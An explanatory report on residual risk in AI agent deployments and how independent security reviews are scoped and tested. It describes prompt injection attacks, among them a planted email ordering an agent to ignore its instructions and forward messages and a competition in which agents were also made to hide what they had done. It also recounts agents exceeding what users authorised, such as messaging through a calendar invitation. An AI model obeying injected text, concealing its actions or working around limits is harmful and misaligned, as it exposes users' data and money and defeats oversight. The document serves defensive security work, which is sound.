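# Residual risk in AI agent deployments and what an independent security review should cover

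## Residual risk and the parts of an AI agent deployment

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that can act through other software as well as write text. It can search a database, send an email, run a program or pay a bill. An organisation's agent deployment consists of the model, the software around it, and the accounts, networks and data it can reach. Organisations add security controls to make harm less likely and less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains with those controls running. In an independent security review, people outside the project try to find out how large that risk is and where in the deployment it lies.

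Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March that the term "agent" had no rigorous, settled definition yet. Anthropic was replying to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes agent systems by their ability to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent more usefully for security work, as a model that directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a fixed script as older software does.

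Much of the difficulty in securing AI agents comes from the fact that they don't follow a fixed script. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for security managers, gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Conventional payment software would stop there, because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription will keep invoices moving, and pay for it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the company would have a contract that nobody authorised.

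### The agent loop

Agent products differ a good deal on the surface, but they run on the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as "run this command and report the output".
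3. The harness executes the tool call.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control goes back to the user.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

The model never accesses a database or mail server directly. It produces text that the harness turns into an action, so ordinary software can always refuse a request before it is executed. Tool output is harder to control because it enters the same context (the text the model works from) as the instructions. Codex assigns a role to each message in its initial prompt, ranking system messages highest and user messages lower, but a role only indicates how much weight a passage should carry and does not prevent the model from acting on it.

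In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in content the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox with instructions to ignore the agent's previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Developers train their models to resist such text, and the success rate of these attacks is now low but not zero.

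### The parts, and an example

As an example, a hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent handles 2,000 tickets a month, or 24,000 a year. One ticket in 1,000, or 24 a year, is hostile, meaning that someone wrote it to manipulate the agent. The agent can query 50,000 customer records, send email and issue refunds of up to $100.

Anthropic counts four components in an agent: model, harness, tools and environment. Splitting the environment further helps in a security review because credentials, network routes and data stores fail in different ways and often belong to different teams.

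| Part | What it is | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that turns context into text, including requests for tool calls | A language model on a provider's servers |
| Harness | The software that passes instructions and context to the model and carries out the tool calls it requests | A program that feeds in each ticket and runs the loop |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model | Customer lookup, email, refunds |
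| Credentials | Keys, tokens and passwords that make other systems accept the agent's requests | Accounts on the database, mail and payment services |
| Execution environment | The machine or container in which the harness and tools run | A server in the retailer's cloud account |
| Network | The connections that the environment can open | Routes to the model provider and the three services, and perhaps to the whole internet |
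| Data stores | Databases, files and saved memory that the agent can read or write | The customer records and the ticket history |

Definitions of "harness" vary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the tools and guardrails, so a reviewer should get a written statement of what the harness covers before relying on anyone's description of it. OpenAI points out that a harness does not isolate anything by itself; isolation comes from the execution environment and the controls around it. In Codex, for example, the sandbox, a restricted space that limits file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. According to Bolin, tools from other sources, including Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, have to enforce their own limits. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. The claim that "the agent runs in a sandbox"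 may therefore be true for only some of the agent's tools.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote in joint guidance on agents that every part of a deployment gives attackers another way in. Web search, for example, brings strangers' text into the context, and access to computing infrastructure gives an attacker somewhere to run malicious scripts. A strong part does not make up for a weak one, so an operator with a well-trained model can still lose money through an overly permissive refund tool.

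### Risk, controls and what remains

Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report, take over the US government's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". They size a risk by combining likelihood and impact, and call the combination exposure. In numbers:

exposure = probability of the event × total loss if it happens

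A 10% chance of losing $50,000 in a year and a 50% chance of losing $10,000 both give an exposure of $5,000 a year, but a small firm might survive the $10,000 loss and not the $50,000 one. It is therefore better to report both the probability and the size of the loss than only their product. The loss should also include secondary losses that follow from the event, such as departing customers and contractual penalties. If a customer file leaks, these could easily be the larger share.

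Quinn and colleagues define inherent risk as the risk an organisation faces before management does anything to alter its severity. They define a security control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and residual risk as what remains after the organisation has carried out its risk responses. Those responses can include adding controls, buying insurance or giving up the activity. NIST's online glossary entry for *residual risk* lists this definition and two narrower ones that refer only to security measures or controls.

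None of these definitions establishes whether the controls work. Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to evaluate that, and this evaluation makes up most of a review of an agent deployment. They also want estimates of likelihood and impact to account for planned controls as well as existing ones. That seems reasonable for a budget but is risky for a launch decision, because a control due next quarter offers no protection yet. A reviewer should keep planned controls in a separate estimate. Their glossary has two useful terms for the comparison that follows: actual residual risk, which remains after management has acted, and target residual risk, which is the amount the organisation would prefer to carry. If the risk is above the acceptable level, the risk owner, the named person who answers for it, has to consider whether to reduce it with further controls, if they can, or avoid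 it altogether.

A preventive control reduces or removes a weakness, for example by limiting the support agent's lookup tool to the record of the customer who opened the ticket. A detective control, such as an alert when the agent queries more than a few records in a minute, warns of an attempted or successful attack. A corrective control reduces the damage afterwards, for instance by cancelling refunds that have not yet cleared. Quinn and colleagues also list deterrent controls, which discourage the attacker, and compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control. The mix matters because some harms are easier to correct than others. The retailer can recover some refunds but cannot recall 50,000 addresses from a stranger's computer, so managing the risk of disclosure depends almost entirely on prevention.

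For agents, the distinction between instructions and enforced controls also applies across those types. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never email customer data to third parties", is more text in the model's context, alongside whatever the hostile ticket contains, and the model may not follow it. An enforced control sits outside the model and applies regardless of what the model outputs, like a mail server that refuses any recipient except the customer on the ticket. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes system prompts, classifiers and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, from limits on its environment, which determine what it can do. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and says that advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews proposed actions, should never be the only protection against an effect that must not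 occur automatically.

Both companies sell models and have some interest in customers doing part of the security work. But the conclusion doesn't depend on their word, because instructions and hostile text reach the model by the same route in the loop. A simple way to sort controls is to assume the attacker writes the model's output directly and check which limits still hold.

Enforced limits also work without anyone having to identify the cause of the harm. Anthropic divides the sources of harm into users who misuse the agent, models that take harmful actions nobody requested, and outside attackers. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of these cases. Instructions still help by making bad attempts less frequent. OpenAI describes a coding agent that is assigned to fix a bug and finds text in the repository with instructions to install an unapproved dependency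 and switch off a security test. Repository rules block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge one, so it may waste time but nothing harmful reaches production.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments quickly. The reachable surface is the systems and data the agent can access, the actions it can take, and the places it can send something. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can cause by itself before a person or system independent of the agent has to make another decision.

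OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to people outside the company. Requiring a person to approve each message limits the send step, but it does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another path the agent may use.

The same thing happens if the retailer puts an approval step on the support agent's email. An employee now sees every outgoing message and would probably notice one containing the customer file. But the agent can still query all 50,000 records before anyone looks, and the results enter its context, go to the model provider and may be stored in a log. If the refund tool has a note field that the recipient can read, the agent can also send data out through that field without an employee seeing it. With email behind an approval, the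 maximum completed effect may well be the bulk read or a long run of refunds, and to reduce it the retailer has to limit those tools directly.

These measures cover impact but not probability. OpenAI attaches no scale to them, so two reviewers could describe the same blast radius quite differently. They are best for finding missing controls. Assessing residual risk also requires an estimate of how often the harm would occur. Likelihood and impact can move in opposite directions. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure in its own deployments, while the possible damage grows as agents gain capability and access.

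### The support agent without controls

With no controls in place, the retailer would face at least these outcomes:

- A hostile ticket induces the agent to query the whole customer table and email the result to an outside address. This takes one success out of 24 attempts a year, and nobody can reverse it.
- A ticket asks for one other customer's address or order history. The loss is small in volume, possibly grave for that customer, and hard to tell from ordinary support work.
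- The agent issues refunds to people who are not owed them. The limit of $100 applies to each refund and not to their number, and one refund for every customer on file would cost $5 million. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the real ceiling is whatever the payment service accepts.
- An attacker uses the agent to send fraudulent messages to customers from the retailer's genuine address.
- The agent misreads the refund policy, with no attacker involved. An error rate of 1% would mean 240 wrongly handled tickets a year, ten times the number of hostile ones.
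- The database account behind the lookup tool turns out to have write access, and the agent alters or deletes records.
- The loop fails to end, and repeated tool calls run up costs or overload the payment service.
- Any of the above happens and the retailer has no record from which to reconstruct it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case close to this one. An organisation lets an agent triage support tickets and look up accounts, then adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises that component and, because the agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up, moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Attackers can therefore get in through a third-party component as well as through hostile text in a ticket.

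The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the support agent as described. Anthropic argues that the losses from not deploying have grown large enough to favour adoption, provided that the product can be made safe. Quinn and colleagues list avoidance as an ordinary response to risk, though it means giving up an opportunity. The retailer can avoid risk one tool at a time rather than rejecting the whole deployment. Without the refund tool, the support agent could still answer questions and queue refund requests for an employee. Customers would wait longer for their money, but a hostile ticket could no longer make the agent issue a refund on its own.

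## Who should review a deployment and how the scope is set

Giving up the refund tool removes one risk, but someone still has to check the limits on the tools the retailer keeps. The team that built the support agent knows it best but also most wants it to launch, so the risk owner needs a second opinion from someone with no stake in whether it does.

### What independence requires

A reviewer is independent if they had no part in building or running the deployment, have no stake in whether it is approved, and are free to report what they find. A consultant who designed the agent's sandbox, for example, would be reviewing her own work. A security company that also sells monitoring software can gain from finding the monitoring poor. A manager who sponsored the project may soften an employee's findings before the risk owner sees them. The contract can help by setting a fee that does not depend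 on the result and requiring a report that goes directly to the risk owner and lists any access the project team refused.

| Type of review | Who does it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The project team | Knows the system and can repeat the work after every change | Shares the assumptions that went into the design |
| Internal audit | Employees outside the project | Knows the business and can return to check repairs | Answers to the same senior management, and may lack agent expertise |
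| Outside review | A separate organisation | Has no career or budget tied to the launch | Sees only what the client shows it, and may want next year's contract |

NIST's (2021) procedures for assessing security controls are meant for both self-assessments and third-party assessments, so following them does not make an assessment independent. For the support agent, the project team should probably do its own assessment first and fix what it finds. An outside reviewer can then concentrate on the few controls that keep a hostile ticket from causing a serious loss.

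The new AI audit laws would not require the retailer to commission this review. Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) mentions standards for auditors' expertise and freedom from financial conflicts of interest, and civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that auditors must evaluate whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Neither California nor New York requires recurring outside audits like these.

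Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the audit duty falls on large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). It does not extend to organisations that only deploy agents built on those models. The duty may cover a developer's own agents, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists risks from the internal use of frontier models among the subjects of the required framework. A published audit summary would give the retailer useful evidence about a supplier, but the auditors would not have examined the support agent's database account. Contracts, privacy law or financial regulation may also require a review, and the retailer should check them separately.

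### Examine, interview and test

NIST SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, gives reviewers three methods. Examining means inspecting or analysing specifications, mechanisms or activities. Interviewing means discussing them with individuals or groups in the organisation. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

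Examination, interviews and testing can produce different findings about the same control. Suppose a reviewer is checking the support agent's refund limit. The payment service's settings show a maximum of $100 per refund. In an interview, a finance manager mentions that staff raise the limit during the December sales and sometimes forget to lower it again. The reviewer then tests a copy of the payment service by requesting one refund of $101, followed by 200 refunds of $100 to the same customer. The service rejects the $101 request, as it should. If it accepts the other 200, an attacker could take $20,000 without exceeding the limit.

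For an agent, examination covers the harness code, tool definitions, account permissions, network rules and past logs. It is the best way to find out what the agent could do, including things it has never done, but it shows little about how the model will respond to a hostile ticket. Interviews are good for finding out who can change the prompt, who would stop the agent at night and whether employees follow the written procedure, but they are poor evidence that a technical block works. A test can show directly that a control stopped an action, though only under the conditions the reviewer tried.

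Agents are also harder to test because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and other national cyber agencies, lists this among the obstacles to assurance. A few direct requests are often enough to check an enforced limit, because the payment service should reject a $101 request every time. Measuring how often the model follows instructions in a hostile ticket takes many runs. A test plan should separate these two kinds of test so that a few refusals by the model aren't mistaken for proof of an enforced limit.

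NIST also describes each method by its depth and coverage, which broadly mean how closely the assessor looks and how much of the system they look at. Reading one tool's code line by line, for example, gives depth but little coverage. NIST's Pillitteri writes that assessors can easily tailor the procedures to an organisation's risk tolerance. In the retailer's case, the assessor should look most closely at email, refunds and the customer table. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2* adds that the method has to suit the objective rather than the assessor's convenience, which matters because interviews are the easiest of the three methods to arrange.

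### Setting the scope

The work starts with an inventory. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, recommend looking for unsanctioned agents as well as approved ones, since employees often adopt coding and desktop agents without going through procurement. For the support agent, the inventory would list each part from the model to the data stores, with its version, settings and responsible team. Settings matter because the same product can be much safer in one company than in another. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score every agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has configured it.

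Next comes a **data-flow and authority map**, which records where information enters and leaves, and whose permission the agent uses at each point. Neelou and colleagues would include the systems the agent logs in to, whether it borrows a user's identity or has its own account, the data it can read or write, its connectors, its outgoing destinations and how much it may do without approval. A first version for the support agent might look like this:

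| Connection | Authority the agent uses | Text that outsiders can write | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Its own account | Every ticket and attachment | Replies to customers |
| Customer database | One account that can read all 50,000 records | Names, addresses and order notes that customers typed in | Records, which enter the model's context |
| Mail service | The retailer's sending address | Customers' replies | Any text, to any recipient |
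| Payment service | An account that can issue refunds of up to $100 | Probably none | Money, and text in the refund note |
| Model provider | A key to the provider's service | None directly | Everything in the context |

The database row shows why the map is useful. A team that expects hostile text only in tickets may overlook an order note that a customer wrote two years ago, which the agent could read while handling someone else's complaint.

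The reviewer can use the map to list the agent's **consequential effects**. The six agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The retailer can start with the outcomes it would face without controls, such as the disclosure of customer data. The reviewer then works backwards from each effect, looking for every path to it. The table shows at least two paths to disclosure, through email and through the refund note, and a review that began with the email tool might have stopped at the first.

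Some paths run through **parts that the provider operates**. The retailer's provider runs the model, and some other providers also host the harness and sandbox. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure and send all outgoing traffic through a compulsory proxy. A customer's reviewer could try to reach a forbidden address from inside a session, but would need Anthropic's own evidence or an outside auditor's report to learn who at Anthropic can alter the proxy. The scope should therefore state for each such part whether the reviewer will test it, rely on a named document or leave it unverified. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Neelou compared this arrangement to cloud computing, where the supplier and the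 customer each secure their own share.

The last step is to write down the exclusions in specific terms, for example: "We did not check how long the model provider keeps customer records that enter the context. The retailer relies on the contract, and the head of customer service has accepted this." An entry such as "Provider systems are out of scope" is too vague to be useful. If an excluded part lies on the path to a consequential effect, the risk owner should know before the review begins, while there is still time to include it.

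The scope should also list the changes that would reopen the review, including a new tool or a new version of the model.

### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton, who is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, published a shorter method in July 2026. His team asks four questions about each proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
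3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned, judged by scope multiplied by severity?
4. What observability does the organisation have, and can it tell the agent's actions from a user's?

Anthropic applied them to an agent that helps its engineers respond to technical incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document about the incident afterwards, but it could not edit or delete anything. Clinton's team found no untrusted content, because the logs and messages were Anthropic's own. The worst outcome they could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel with restricted access. Every action went to the company's security monitoring system.

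In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the cause before the responsible engineer arrived. It then asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix over Slack. A person reviewed the code before it reached production, and Anthropic's staff reconstructed the episode from the logs. Clinton concludes that access limits should not depend on what today's model seems able to do.

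The case also shows a gap in the first question. Clinton writes that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is near zero and the organisation should move quickly. But by his account this agent took in none and still did something nobody had planned. Human review of code changes kept the consequences small. The agent may also have taken in untrusted content through the logs it read. Neelou and colleagues treat logs as a channel for prompt injection, because an attacker may be able to get text into a log line. For example, if a production log records the username from a failed login attempt, the agent will read text written by a stranger. Clinton does not discuss this possibility for Anthropic's logs, and a reviewer would want to test it.

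For the support agent, the first two questions produce much of the authority map, and the third leads to the list of effects. The questions do not require evidence that the answers are true, an account of the parts a provider runs, or a record of what nobody checked. They also do not prompt anyone to look at neighbouring agents, which mattered in Anthropic's own case. The exercise is quick enough to run on every request, and it would put the support agent in the group that needs a full review because strangers write the tickets. Clinton presents it as a way to find the conditions for approving a use rather than to reach a verdict, but an independent reviewer must also be able to conclude that no acceptable conditions exist.

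### What narrower assessments miss

A **model-only test** sends hostile prompts to the model and counts how often it complies. This helps estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how much damage it would do. The test doesn't include the customer database or payment service, so a 1% success rate could mean a rude reply or the loss of 50,000 records. It also leaves out the harness, which may pass the model more data than the designers intended or retry a rejected refund until it succeeds.

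In a **conventional penetration test**, testers try to break into computer systems as an attacker would, for example through an exposed server or with a stolen password. Such a test could easily reveal that the support agent's server accepts connections from the internet. The hostile ticket, however, requires no break-in. The attacker uses the ordinary contact form, and the agent then uses its own valid accounts and approved tools, so each step looks like support work. A tester who looks only for unauthorised access could give the system a clean report. The six agencies therefore ask for tests that specifically target the behaviour of agents, including both penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

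In a **paper audit**, the auditor reads policies, diagrams and certificates and may never send the agent a ticket. The audit can show that the retailer has named a risk owner and written an incident plan, but not that the refund limit holds. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the published method behind the study by Neelou and colleagues, notes that a vendor can hold a certificate for good governance while its agent runs without an operating-system sandbox. In their sample, the correlation between a vendor's certificates and the agent's technical defences was near zero once they excluded monitoring. The defence scores also come from public documents rather than tests of the agents, which weakens the finding. Still, these data give little support for treating a certificate as a sign of a well-defended agent.

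### The AI Risk Quadrant study

Neelou and colleagues published their scores for 100 agents in ten classes on 3 June 2026, as the edition for the second quarter. Each agent gets three numbers:

- **Attack surface (A)**, from 1 to 10, combines ten weighted factors, such as outside data and tool execution. Scorers add points where someone has published an attack on that particular agent.
- **Blast radius (B)**, also from 1 to 10, covers code execution, files, network access, credentials, autonomous action and access to infrastructure.
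- **Defence controls (D)**, from 0 to 15, is the sum of five scores of up to 3 points, for input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

The strength of the evidence caps each defence score. A control can earn 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, for example by reading the source code. Technical documentation from the vendor allows 2, and an inference from the agent's architecture allows 1. A formula then combines the three numbers:

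AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

With D at 7, the score equals B. Stronger defences raise the score and weaker ones lower it, and the paper treats a higher score as better. However, a larger blast radius also raises the score, which makes it misleading as a measure of residual risk. Suppose two agents have the same attack surface of 6 and the same weak defences of 3. The one with a blast radius of 4 scores about 2.8, which falls in the paper's "critical risk" band. The one with a blast radius of 8 scores about 5.5, or "low risk", although it could do more damage. The score is designed to express how much capability an organisation can adopt, so it should not be used to estimate expected harm. The separate factor scores are more useful to a reviewer.

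The study's best-known result is that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification, which means that only 17% of the defence points it awarded rest on public evidence, such as published research, inspectable code or documented compliance. The researchers did not test the defences behind the other 83% and find them broken. Neelou told Help Net Security that independent verification means evidence from public sources, not confidential vendor documents. A buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement might find good evidence for some of these controls, and should ask for it.

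The authors also judge that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Their examples include a voice agent that issues a refund and a browser agent that submits a payment. Logs from such an agent help investigators afterwards but do not prevent the loss. The same applies to the retailer's outgoing email, so the retailer's reviewer should ask how long an alert takes to reach someone and what the agent could finish in that time.

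Of the agents, 98% combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to act on external systems or send information out. The support agent has all three. Tool execution reportedly explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, partly because code execution alone makes up a fifth of the blast-radius score.

These figures describe default configurations documented in public sources. So a closed product with excellent but undisclosed controls will score badly, and a customer who has switched on every safeguard has a better system than the one ranked. An automated pipeline of AI systems produced the scores, and people reviewed flagged results and approved the final set. Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters could reach different scores and that it has low confidence in those for input and output filtering. Its overview page, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, warns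 that the work is no substitute for a buyer's own security evaluation.

Adversa AI, an agent-security company, leads the project, and the contributors include people from other security vendors. Help Net Security calls the researchers independent. They may have no stake in whether a particular agent is approved, but they have an interest in buyers thinking agents need more protection. Readers can use the published scoring rules to check the researchers' judgements, and the factors are a good source of questions for a first meeting with a vendor.

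### The six agencies' guidance

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical case:

| Risk class | The agencies' case | What to include in the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's access to contracts and payments | Every account the agent can use and what it permits |
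| Design and configuration | A scheduling component gives an attacker a route from a support agent to billing and refunds | Third-party components, and whether the system checks permission at each request |
| Behaviour | An update agent deletes firewall logs because someone added that request to a routine instruction | Actions that the permissions allow but nobody intended |
| Structural | Agents keep handing tasks to one another until resources run short, and one then selects a malicious tool | Links between agents, and what happens when one of them fails |
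| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment together and nobody can tell which one caused the error | Whether the logs connect each action to a request and an identity |

The classes overlap. In the first case, for example, the compromised tool is a third-party component, and the logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's identity. A reviewer can use the table to check for omissions, but a finding may fit more than one row.

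The agencies' long list of voluntary deployment measures includes "regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures", but the agencies don't specify how often to hold these reviews or how to judge a reviewer's independence. An annual review might be enough for a low-risk agent, the only kind they recommend adopting for now. Neelou and colleagues recommend a new audit every quarter because products and known weaknesses change so quickly. On either schedule, a model upgrade made the week after a review would go unreviewed until the next one, so the retailer also needs the list of changes that reopen the review.

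The agencies say that analyzing components separately is insufficient, because security risks often emerge from how components interact. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each process, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. For instance, issuing a $100 refund is unsafe if the customer has already received one. The support agent may have no record of the earlier refund, and the payment service may check only the amount. The retailer would then lose money even though both components worked as specified.

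They also consider reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible" because current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. That seems a good reason for a review to give more weight to enforced limits, which are much less sensitive to wording, than to a model's score on a set of hostile prompts.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

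An agreed list of controls for agents would make all this easier for reviewers. NIST is working on one in the form of overlays, which adapt selected controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, includes separate planned overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents, but both are still proposed use cases. Only the overlay for predictive AI has got as far as an annotated outline, which NIST released in January. The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

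NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) summarised the replies to its request for information on agent security in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026). Commenters broadly agreed that agents bring novel threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, so they indicate demand for guidance rather than how well any control works.

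On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise organisations to have independent external auditors assess their control, monitoring and detection arrangements, and to start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but deployers can use them too.

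Deployers should be careful about using the agencies' definition of a "control incident" to set the scope of a review. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. It excludes actions produced by prompt injection, because those count as instructed. If the retailer copied the definition into its review scope, the review would not cover the hostile ticket.

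Until the agent overlays exist, reviewers can work from the general catalogue. Adversa AI matches its defence factors to families of NIST controls. For example, it matches limits on actions to access control, and monitoring to audit and accountability. Competent reviewers could still choose different controls from those families for the same agent, so each should write down which controls they chose and why.

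## The model: manipulated inputs and unrequested actions

Whichever controls a reviewer picks, testing can start with the model, because it chooses the tool calls that every other part of the deployment has to allow or refuse. Suppose the support agent sends $100 to a customer who had no right to a refund. This could happen in three ways:

- The ticket contained an attacker's instructions to issue the refund, and the model followed them.
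- The model made a mistake, such as mixing up two orders or misreading the refund policy.
- The model had the order and the policy right, but went beyond what anyone had authorised because a refund was the quickest way to resolve the complaint.

The payment record would look the same each time, but the remedies differ. Keeping strangers' text out of the context would stop only the first refund. A clearer policy or a second check of the order number might prevent the mistake. Preventing the overreach requires a firm limit on what the agent may do to finish a task.

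Anthropic (2026) gave NIST several examples that involve no attacker. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent mistakenly deletes everything that fits either one. Another agent has no access to email, so it sends a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. A third cannot open the personnel system, so it works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The calendar and salary agents break no permissions, but both go beyond what the user meant to authorise.

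Common definitions of a security incident fit such cases badly. Anthropic points out that NIST's guidance on incident response centres on events that occur "without lawful authority", and that its seven examples all begin with an attacker. The agent that edited the calendar had valid access to it. The newer definition of a "control incident" covers such cases but leaves out prompt injection. The retailer's incident plan should therefore name all three causes, or staff may have nowhere to report one of them.

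An investigator can often narrow down the cause by removing the suspicious passage and replaying the ticket several times on a copy of the deployment. If the refund no longer occurs, the passage probably caused it. If the refund still occurs, the model's recorded reasoning may help distinguish a mistake from overreach, though that reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why the model acted.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

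*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. The support agent could be good at refusing rude or dangerous requests and still follow an instruction in an order note.

Databases once had much the same weakness. Suppose a web form builds a database command by pasting a customer's surname between single quotation marks. The name O'Brien breaks the command, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to run the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can use this flaw to add commands, which is known as SQL injection.

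Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the customer's surname belongs, and the database works out the structure of the command from that alone. The program sends the surname separately, and the database treats it only as a value to look up. As long as the program uses placeholders everywhere, nothing a customer types into the form can become a command.

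A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query. CAISI's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking explains that agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. The harness can mark where a ticket begins and ends, and the developer can train the model to give less weight to the text between the marks. But the same network processes the marks, the ticket and the instructions, and all three influence the output. Training makes the model less likely to obey the ticket, but the model's software never rejects an instruction because it came from the wrong place. A tester can therefore measure the model's resistance only as a rate, whereas a programmer can check a parameterised query by reading the code.

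The retailer can't solve this by removing requests from tickets, because customers write to make requests. An honest customer or a thief could write "Please send the refund to my new card", and the retailer can't tell which from the wording alone.

Besides tickets, hostile text can reach the agent through retrieved documents, stored memory and tool outputs, according to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang. Memory is hard to defend because the harm can come long after the text was saved. A false note that the agent saved in March could affect a refund in June, when the current ticket is harmless and any scan of the original text is long over. Anthropic adds that an agent can corrupt its memory without an attacker, by saving a wrong inference and treating it as settled. If the support agent keeps notes between tickets, a test that starts every conversation with an empty memory will miss both problems.

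### How often attacks succeed

The most detailed public figures come from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for work such as shopping or finance, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario had an ordinary task from a user, one place where an attacker could plausibly write, and a specific harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. In one, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the user's summary, so the user misses the deadline.

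The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

These rates depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the result and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. They asked for 67,634 verdicts, and about 13% of those submissions succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts. Neither figure is the chance that a given hostile ticket will work against the support agent. A small number of skilled participants also disproportionately influenced the results, so the average probably understates what a good attacker can do.

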